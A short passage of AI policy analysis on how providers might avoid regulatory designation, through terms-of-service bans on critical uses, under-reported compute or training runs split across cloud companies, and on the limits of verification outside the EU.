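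A provider could try to avoid designation under a dependence test by forbidding critical uses in its terms of service. If customers obeyed, the risk would fall and avoiding designation would be justified. If 12 power and water operators ignored the ban, the provider might deny knowing about their use while still collecting their fees. Declarations from customers would make this harder, although an operator that wanted to keep a cheap model could understate its reliance on it.

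Compute figures can also be manipulated. Erben and colleagues warn that providers could under-report compute, fail to declare a training run or divide the work among several cloud companies. They suggest comparing separate estimates, but say this cannot reliably detect a provider that falsifies the underlying data. About three-quarters of data centres are outside the EU, where the Commission has little power to check them.
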